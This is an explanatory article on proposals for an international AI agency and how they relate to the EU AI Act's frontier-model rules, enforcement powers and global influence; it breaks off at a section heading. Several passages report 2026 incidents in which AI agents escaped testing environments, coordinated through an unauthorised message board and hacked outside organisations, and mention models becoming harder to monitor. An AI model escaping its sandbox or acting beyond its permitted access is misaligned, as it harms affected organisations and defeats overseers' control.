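# Proposals for an international AI agency and their relation to EU regulation of AI

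## What an international AI agency is and how the idea developed

An international AI agency would be a permanent organisation of several states, with its own staff and mandate, for dealing with the dangers of the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. Scholars have proposed one since 2018 and political leaders since 2023. The proposals range from a forum where governments agree on technical standards to an inspectorate that could check what AI companies do. The European Union already has a binding law on AI, the AI Act, and since September 2026 its executive, the European Commission, has also backed the idea of an international body. People disagree about whether the AI Act makes an international agency unnecessary or will fall short without one.

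### Frontier AI and the dangers in view

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, summarising case law and answering questions about chemistry, whereas older systems mostly did one thing each. The governments at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 similarly defined frontier AI as any highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Summit*. A model that counts as frontier AI one year may be ordinary the next, which makes it harder to write laws about frontier AI.

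The most obvious danger is misuse. Someone could use a capable model to break into computer networks or work out how to make a biological weapon. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued at the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) easier to acquire in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

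Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop or correct it. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from the American company OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The incident fell well short of the lasting loss of control that the proposals aim to prevent, but it meant the concern was no longer purely hypothetical.

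Another risk is competition between states. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) describes an "AI race" in which developers, countries and regional blocs compete for technological superiority, cut corners on safety to stay ahead, and may worsen existing conflicts or start new ones. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, gave the Security Council a slightly different list of risks: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power.

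All of these dangers cross borders, which is the basic argument for acting internationally. Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue in economic terms that when the effects of an activity spill over into other countries, national rules tend to conflict, and each government has limited ability and willingness to control what its decisions do abroad. They conclude that rules have to reach as far as the effects do. Such rules would not necessarily need a new agency to oversee them, and much of the disagreement starts with whether they do.

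### Treaties, organisations, supranational bodies and EU agencies

Writers on the subject use several legal terms loosely, and four of them need keeping apart.

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds those that ratify it, meaning they formally accept its obligations. It need not create an organisation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, commits most of the world's states not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the EU and countries outside Europe, such as Canada, Japan and Uruguay. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), no signatory had ratified the convention by March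 2026, so it was not legally binding on any of them at that date.

An intergovernmental organisation has its own staff, budget and headquarters, but its member states decide which obligations they accept. The example raised most often in this debate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It is more than ten years older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which shows that an organisation can exist before the treaty that gives it most of its work. In AI, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed the year before. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) describes its aim as promoting international cooperation and global governance, a much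 looser role than inspection.

A supranational body can bind its member states without each of them agreeing to each decision. The EU is the standard example. On most subjects its governments vote by qualified majority, which requires 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, and a government that loses the vote must still comply. Some authors use the term more loosely. Golpayegani and colleagues apply it to the United Nations and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, though they note that the OECD's recommendation on AI creates no legal obligation. The UN Security Council comes close to the strict sense, because its fifteen members can take decisions that bind all the other UN members, but each of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto those decisions.

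An EU agency is a body with its own legal personality under EU law, separate from the Commission. The European Medicines Agency, for instance, assesses new drugs, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise them. The EU has no such agency to supervise frontier AI. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is part of the Commission. The EU could create a "European AI agency" through its own legislation, whereas an international agency would need the agreement of states outside the EU.

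The type of body matters, and so does how binding its rules are. To assess this, Erdélyi and Goldsmith use a test from Abbott and Snidal, two scholars of international institutions. It considers how precise a rule is, how far it obliges anyone, and whether a third party has the authority to interpret and apply it. Hard law is strong on all three, and soft law is weaker on at least one. The AI Act is hard law, while the declarations governments have issued at AI summits are weak on all three. An agency's rules could fall in between, for example if it wrote very precise standards that no state had to adopt.

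### How the EU makes law

The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend and adopt them. Both must approve the same text, which they usually agree on in three-way negotiations with the Commission. The AI Act took about three years. The Commission proposed it in 2021, negotiations opened in June 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024.

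The AI Act is a regulation, the strongest form of EU legislation. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. A directive, the other main form, sets a goal and leaves each state to write the law that achieves it. Golpayegani and colleagues stress that, unlike ordinary international law, a regulation binds private companies as well as governments, and that individuals can rely on it in national courts. An OECD or UNESCO recommendation is addressed to governments, which may ignore it. By default, a new international agency's decisions would also not bind an AI company in Paris or Munich until EU or national law made them binding.

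### From a scholarly proposal to government statements

Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, published the first version of their paper in 2018. They proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, a forum where governments, industry and universities would discuss AI and set standards. By the 2020 version they were less attached to creating a new body. Several existing or recent groupings, including UNESCO and the OECD, had since taken up AI, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith accepted that governments might repurpose one of these instead. These groupings produced soft law. The OECD's 2019 recommendation was the first intergovernmental document on AI, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics followed in November 2021 with the support of 193 countries.

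The comparison with nuclear energy became popular in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In May, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. In June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was favourable to the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Since then, people have used "an IAEA for AI" as shorthand for the stronger proposals.

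In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, called for a milder kind of body, one that would advise on the risks and benefits of AI. Her model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for policymakers but does not regulate. She made the proposal in her State of the Union address, the annual speech in which the Commission's president reviews the past year and sets out priorities for the next (EPRS, 2026). The UN has since created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with Bengio as a co-chair, so the kind of body she proposed now largely exists.

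In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. All 28 governments present, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the EU. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but they planned to work through existing international forums and founded no agency. The more lasting result was the creation of national bodies. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, and other countries did the same. More than 100 civil society organisations called the summit "a missed opportunity", saying it was closed to outsiders and dominated by big technology companies. Later summits were held in Seoul in May 2024, where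 AI companies signed voluntary Frontier Safety Commitments, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026.

Some scientists thought this was not enough. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from September 2024, called for an international body to bring the national safety authorities together. The body would first ensure that every state registers advanced models, requires disclosures about them and sets "tripwires", meaning warning signs that trigger action. Later it might help to enforce safety standards, for instance by making market access depend on compliance. The statement described even this as an initial mechanism and said that states should go further in the long run.

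A year later, in September 2025, a large group of scientists and public figures issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A red line here is a use or behaviour of AI that no government would permit under any circumstances. The signatories asked governments for an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but did not ask for an agency as such. The joint statements that governments published in the autumn of 2026 contain no agreement on red lines.

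Those statements came quickly after a summer of incidents with AI agents. On 16 September 2026 von der Leyen again discussed AI in her State of the Union address. She promised to bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support efforts to "pace the frontier", and to keep working with like-minded partners on evaluation, verification and early warning, according to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026). Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she had Canada and the United Kingdom in mind, among other partners. Five days later she and leaders of 20 countries signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks UN members to explore creating an international institution for that purpose. The President of the Republic of Finland published the call. The Commission's technology chief,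 Henna Virkkunen, has said that the EU will keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

In the UN General Assembly's debate that month, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to a count cited by the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. At the meeting, Altman asked for common international standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

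The most recent and most cautious step is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed on 9 November by the leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the heads of nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The declaration, published in full on Government.nl, commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to sharing information on serious incidents. The signatories pointed to the existing network of national AI institutes for the evaluation work. On cooperation over incidents, they said only that they saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Commission did not sign the declaration.

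### Five views and four questions

Governments have thus agreed on many of the problems AI poses but on very little about which institutions should deal with them, and there are five competing positions. Some hold that the EU should rely on the AI Act and on the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules abroad because firms and governments find it easier to adopt them. Others want a full international agency that sets standards, inspects and certifies. A third group wants the EU to launch a narrower organisation with whichever states are willing. A fourth would start with a European AI agency and leave the international one for later. The last group opposes any new international agency and would rather link existing bodies.

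The choice between these views depends on which risks existing laws do not cover, whether an agency could verify that states and companies keep their commitments, whether the United States and China would take part, and how an agency's decisions would take legal effect in the EU.

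## The case for relying on EU law and its influence abroad

A new international agency would need a treaty, a budget and governments willing to let its inspectors in. The EU already has a binding law, officials who can demand access to the most capable models, and fines large enough to matter to the companies that build them. Under Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA, the law applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic want European customers, so they have to follow European rules. Those who favor relying on the Act can conclude that the task now is to enforce it, and that negotiators could spend years creating a body that only duplicates powers the EU already has.

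Some of those who want tough enforcement also want an international body. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, urged EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the frontier rules in full and to back an international Technology Stability Board proposed by Canada. Whether the Act could be enough without an international body depends mostly on how the Commission uses its powers and on how far the rules change what companies do outside Europe.

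### Which models fall under the strictest rules

The Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models, and the lower tier covers nearly all of them. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers of these models must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

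The upper tier covers what the law calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition as amended to July 2026, puts a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for the lower tier. This threshold is crude, but a developer knows how much compute the training used before anyone has tested the model.

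The threshold can also go out of date, because better training methods produce the same abilities with less computation. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, though the figure is still 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office.

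The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the duty to notify can arise before training ends. In its notification, the company may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission then accepts or rejects. If the Commission itself designated the model, the company must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date.

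### Four duties and a code of practice

Providers of these models have four further duties under Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives in full:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from the model's development, its release or its use.
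- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
- They must keep the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on secure.

Providers of ordinary open-source models are exempt from some of the lower-tier duties, but providers of models with systemic risk must meet every duty in both tiers, even if the models are open source, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Supporters of an international agency worry about much the same risks. The Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

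Article 55 is short and leaves open how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists specific measures that a company can take. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a company signs. Until a European technical standard exists, a company can use the Code to demonstrate that it complies. A company that does not sign must convince the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

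*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and describes Meta as the most prominent company not to sign. The Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information and to provide more detail. Meta therefore has a less convenient way than Google of proving that it meets the same legal duties.

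The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, but this extension matters less and less for the most advanced models, because companies replace them every few months.

### The powers available since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to compel it.

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can demand the documentation providers must keep, plus anything else it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through programming interfaces and access to source code.

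The European Commission's more detailed *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) goes further. It also lets evaluators ask for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can have every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot watch the test. When it appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. This is nearly as much access as supporters of an international inspectorate could ask for, at least for models on sale in Europe.

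Article 93 lets the Commission order a company to comply, to reduce a serious risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct. The July regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission's initial assessment finds an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

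Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure sets the limit only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion. The current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 101*, applies the same ceiling to companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model, so a company gains little by refusing to cooperate. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these failures, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, which does not appear in the current text.

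Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum fine is lower than under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (6 per cent), or the EU's data protection law (4 per cent). But the Commission imposes these fines directly, whereas data protection law is enforced through 27 national systems, an arrangement that Christoph blames for delays and uneven results.

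### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, a few weeks before these powers took effect. According to the preamble to the amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The main change was a delay for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. The rules for these systems were due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators also relaxed a duty on AI literacy, so companies no longer have to ensure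 that their staff understand AI well enough, but must take measures to support that understanding. They tightened the law by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and this ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists this as the ninth prohibited practice.

The Omnibus left the frontier rules unchanged. The Commission's online edition marks every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and there are no such marks in the articles on classification, notification, information requests, evaluations and fines. *Article 55*, an independent reference page checked against the official consolidated text, lists the four duties as unchanged since the EU adopted them. But the AI Office has more work, because it now also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose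 model, as well as AI systems inside very large platforms and search engines.

### Enforcement so far

Since 2025 the AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its help site, the European Commission describes these as a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

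The Commission used the formal powers for the first time in late August 2026. Its technology chief, Virkkunen, told Euractiv that it had demanded information from the main developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received requests, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

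The summer's incidents then gave the AI Office its first real cases. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and broken into three organisations. Both companies disclosed documents voluntarily. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November the Commission had asked for further details. Uuk, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, says it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

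On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing.

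After four months, the public record consists only of questions. That is modest for a law with such strong powers, but not unusually slow. The main duties of the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, within months. According to Christoph, none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission began requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. If proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic open this winter, the AI Office will be on a similar timetable.

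The shortage of staff is more worrying. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when the powers took effect. This unofficial press figure works out at roughly one person for each company that received a request in August, and some of those companies employ thousands. The team that enforced the Digital Services Act was larger and included people with years of experience in competition cases. According to Christoph, Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

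Staff numbers matter because the system starts from companies' own reports. A developer counts its own training compute, runs its own evaluations and writes its own risk assessment. Pour Demain and its partners make this point in an open letter and ask the EU to build the capacity to check such claims. The Commission already has the legal power to check them but lacks the people and expertise. Supporters of relying on the Act can fairly reply that the EU can hire evaluators without anyone else's permission, whereas an international agency would need a treaty first.

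### How EU rules could spread abroad

Even good enforcement inside the EU would leave much of the problem unaddressed, because companies develop most frontier models elsewhere and the models' effects cross borders. The Act can only substitute for an international agency if it also changes behaviour in other countries, an influence known as the Brussels effect.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and distinguished two forms of it. In one, a company adapts its product to EU rules and sells the same version everywhere, because keeping separate versions would cost more. In the other, foreign governments copy the rules, often at the urging of companies that already comply and want their competitors to have to do the same.

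Bradford also set out when the company route should work. The EU market must be too valuable to give up, and the EU must be willing to set strict rules and able to enforce them. The rules should concern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. And it must be impractical for the company to follow one standard in Europe and a looser one elsewhere.

Under the last condition, some parts of the AI Act are likely to spread abroad and others are not. A developer trains a model once and then offers it in many countries. If it tests the model for dangerous knowledge of biology, the results hold for every market, and it can hardly protect the model's weights against theft for European customers only. The evaluation and security duties in Article 55 should therefore spread well. The duty to tell users they are talking to a chatbot is less likely to spread, because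 a company can show the label in Europe and leave it out elsewhere. Mitigations fall in between, because a company could filter certain answers in one region, but a change made in training affects the model everywhere.

A company can also avoid EU rules by delaying a model's release in Europe or not releasing it there. This is costly if European sales matter to the company, but much less so if it sells mainly in its home market.

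The best evidence for the company route is that leading American developers signed the Code of Practice even though their own government opposes this kind of regulation. OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, according to Euractiv. It is harder to tell how much of these companies' safety work is due to the Act. Many had already made voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, more than a year before the Act's duties applied to them, and they might have run most of the same tests anyway. Showing a strong Brussels effect would require a case in which a company changed a model worldwide because of a European demand, and the information requests have not yet publicly led to one.

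Governments have been less receptive than companies. In *Risk without borders*, the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish foreign-policy think tank, describes their reactions as mixed. India looks to the Act for inspiration, especially to its risk-based approach and human oversight requirements. Some civil society groups in South Africa warn against copying European digital rules uncritically. China has developed its own safety framework and made its own proposals for global governance. In the United States, polls suggest that the public would support a similar law, but the Trump administration has revoked its predecessor's order on safe AI and tried to stop states from regulating AI.

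The Commission does not seem to count on the Brussels effect either. According to Uuk's summary of *Financial Times* reporting, Virkkunen is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, on the grounds that incidents like the Hugging Face hack are often international and likely to recur. She would have less reason to do so if she thought the market alone would spread EU rules abroad.

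A weaker form of influence looks more realistic. Christoph points out that the AI safety institutes of several countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, are working with the EU on common evaluation methods. If the AI Office obtains useful information about frontier models, regulators elsewhere can build on it without adopting the Act. This would spread knowledge and perhaps practices, but it would not bind companies outside the EU market.

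### Is the Act a good model?

Some critics of the Act's design think it regulates too much, while others think it leaves out the most serious dangers.

The Elcano Institute takes the second position. It divides malicious uses of AI into nine kinds and finds that the Act deals extensively with only one, state surveillance and oppression. The Act partially covers disinformation, fake and abusive content, fraud, and cyber offence. It does not directly cover biological and chemical weapons, AI agents deliberately released to cause harm, autonomous weapons, or the concentration of power.

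Elcano accepts that there is a reason for this. The EU did not want to regulate the same thing twice, and making a bioweapon or breaking into a computer network was a crime long before the AI Act. That works inside the EU, where other laws fill many of the gaps. A foreign government that copied only the AI Act would get the gaps without those other laws, and Elcano doubts that any government wants to import the EU's entire rulebook.

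This is a good argument against expecting other governments to copy the Act. It is much weaker as an argument against the Act's influence through companies, because a developer that sells in Europe has to comply whatever its own government thinks. Part of the criticism is also out of date. Elcano complained that the Act did not prohibit AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material, but the Omnibus has since banned systems that produce them.

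Elcano arguably understates how far Article 55 addresses biological weapons and cyberattacks. It treats the systemic-risk duties as generic, but the Commission reads them as covering these dangers, so the developer of a frontier model has a legal duty to assess whether its model would help someone make a pathogen and to mitigate that risk. Elcano is right that the duty is vague. Article 55 does not set a level of risk above which a company must not release a model, and much depends on how the Code and the AI Office fill in that detail. Military AI is a plainer gap because the Act excludes it altogether.

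The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo is among those who say the Act over-regulates. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus did not fix this. She calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU postponed the demands when it should have rethought them. She may well be right, but she is criticizing the part of the Act that governs uses such as recruitment and credit, which an international agency for frontier AI would not deal with.

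The frontier rules apply to far fewer companies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that adapts someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Most European firms that work with AI will never come near that threshold. For the few developers that train frontier models, evaluation and security add little to the cost of training.

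The two halves of the law are politically linked, however. Complaints about the high-risk rules led the EU to reopen the Act less than two years after it entered into force. Legislators left the frontier rules unchanged this time, but Elcano warns that narrowing the Act damages its reputation abroad, and foreign governments deciding whether to copy a European rule will notice that the EU has postponed some of its rules.

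## The case for an agency that sets standards, inspects and certifies

The AI Act applies only within the EU market, and EU legislators can postpone or narrow its rules. Supporters of a full international agency want states to agree on minimum rules for frontier AI and fund a common body to check compliance. The more ambitious proposals would have the agency oversee governments as well as companies.

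### The argument step by step

Supporters of such an agency start from three claims: the harm from frontier AI crosses borders, each state gains by regulating less than its rivals, and no state can see well enough what the others are doing. They infer that a common body must set the rules and check compliance. Evidence can support or weaken the three claims, but someone could accept them all and still reject the conclusion.

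The claim that AI risks cross borders is the best supported. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can use many models from anywhere, either through the developer's servers or by downloading an open version. A thief could copy a closed model, and an attacker could release a pathogen far from where an AI system helped to design it. Using a frontier model takes little computing power compared with training one, so a country without any AI industry can still face the risks. Even governments that have not endorsed an agency accept that the risks are international. The Paris Declaration of November 2026, in the text on Government.nl, describes them as inherently global and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage them all alone. That is a reason to cooperate, but not obviously a reason to create a powerful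 agency.

Whether states gain by regulating less is harder to settle, but it matters because, if they do, rival states can both end up worse off. Suppose two rivals can each regulate strictly or loosely. If both are strict, each gets a benefit of 3. If both are loose, accidents become more likely and each gets 1. If only one is loose, it takes the lead in AI and gets 4, while the strict state falls behind and gets 0. Each state does better by being loose, whether the other is strict (4 rather than 3) or loose (1 rather than 0). In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

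Now suppose that a loose state bears more of the danger itself, so that being the only loose one is worth 2. A state that expects its rival to be strict prefers to be strict too, because it gets 3 when both are strict. It will still choose loose rules if it expects the rival to do so. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and here inspection might be enough, because once each state can see that the other is strict, neither wants to loosen its rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspection only reveals the cheating, so the agency would also need a penalty, which in this example must reduce the value of being loose by more than 1.

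The record so far doesn't fit either game well. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the United States, China, the EU and Britain had all made frontier regulation government policy, mainly because they worried about their own security. No international agency forced them to. Since then, the Trump administration has revoked the American executive order, and the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems while keeping those for frontier models. Competition seems to weaken regulation, but it has not pushed every state towards having no regulation.

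The claim that states cannot see what others do is only partly true. Until recently, Belfield observes, even a company's own government learned of a new model only when the company announced it or chose to give notice. Foreign governments presumably knew less. But Belfield thinks a single training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people, and a rival government could easily find a data centre of that size. It would still struggle to tell what the chips inside were computing or how careful the developer was.

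A common agency would need far fewer arrangements than states inspecting each other. If twenty states each wanted to inspect the other nineteen, they would need 380 arrangements, whereas an agency would need twenty. Most countries also lack the experts to inspect anyone, so they would gain from sharing the agency's. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty without an international inspectorate, but that suited two countries with similar arsenals and large budgets.

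Erdélyi and Goldsmith add that writing rules is only a small part of regulating. Someone also has to notice new problems, supervise, enforce, and revise rules that no longer work. States could write the rules at a conference, but the other work is ongoing, so it is a better argument for a permanent organisation than the need for common rules.

### What an agency could do

Two surveys from 2023 classified the proposals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes four models: a commission that builds scientific consensus, a governance organisation that sets standards and monitors compliance, a partnership that widens access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. *International AI Institutions*, by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, identifies seven models in the literature. It adds emergency response and forums for political agreement,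 and separates bodies that coordinate national policies from bodies that enforce rules.

Both surveys sort the proposals by type of institution. Sorting them by task is also useful, because a single institution may combine tasks that need very different powers. The proposals include nine main tasks.

**Scientific assessment**, in which experts review the research and tell governments what it implies, is the least demanding function. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has 40 members and needs no power over anyone. It can work from published research, but a panel without access to unpublished results will tend to lag behind the companies.

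**Setting standards** takes permanent technical staff who can specify, for example, how to test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. These staff need to know how developers work, so companies have to share some of their methods. The standards need not be binding. In civil aviation, governments that cannot meet an international standard must report how their practice differs, so that other governments know.

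**Incident exchange** needs a secure channel, staff on call at all hours and an agreed definition of an incident. According to Xinhua, at the Security Council in September 2026 Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, and Altman asked for a fast system of reporting and classification. Altman also wanted secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other of new vulnerabilities. A legal duty to report matters more than the number of staff, because companies and governments have every reason to keep quiet about embarrassing accidents. States set a good precedent five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when they adopted a convention that obliges them to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

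**Model testing** is far more demanding. The agency would need specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biology, whom AI companies also want to hire, and enough computing power to run the tests. The specialists would need access to models before release, ideally including versions without the usual safety filters. The AI Office has most of the legal powers needed for such testing in the EU but is short of staff. An international agency could avoid some of the cost by leaving the tests to national AI safety institutes and comparing their results.

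**Inspection** means visiting a laboratory or data centre to check whether a company's or state's declarations are true. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff in total, and its inspectors can enter nuclear sites because states have accepted agreements that allow it. AI inspectors would need a similar right of entry, technical methods that work, and strict rules on trade secrets.

**Certification** is a formal finding that a state, company or model meets the standard. It requires few staff beyond the inspectors. Its force depends on the laws of member states, which determine the consequences of lacking a certificate. Refusing a certificate could cost a country or company billions, so a fair appeal procedure is necessary.

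Convening governments in an emergency takes only a small staff, but somebody must have the authority to do it quickly. The head of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency even if the affected country objects. An AI agency that needed a unanimous vote first would probably be too slow. The agency would also need reliable information about what had happened, so the power to convene governments is of little use without testing or incident reports.

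Joint research needs a lot of money but almost no legal power. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which has about as many staff as the IAEA. A joint AI safety project would need computing power and access to frontier models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need safety work.

**Sharing benefits** could mean giving poorer countries computing time, training or access to models. This would give countries without frontier companies a reason to join the agency. Since its foundation, the IAEA has promoted nuclear energy as well as checking that states do not misuse it. In both fields, technology that helps a country develop may also help someone do harm.

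Existing bodies do some of this work, especially scientific assessment and testing. Nobody yet inspects or certifies frontier AI internationally, and those two functions require states to give up the most control. The three most developed designs differ mainly in how they try to get states to accept that loss of control.

### An organisation that starts with soft law

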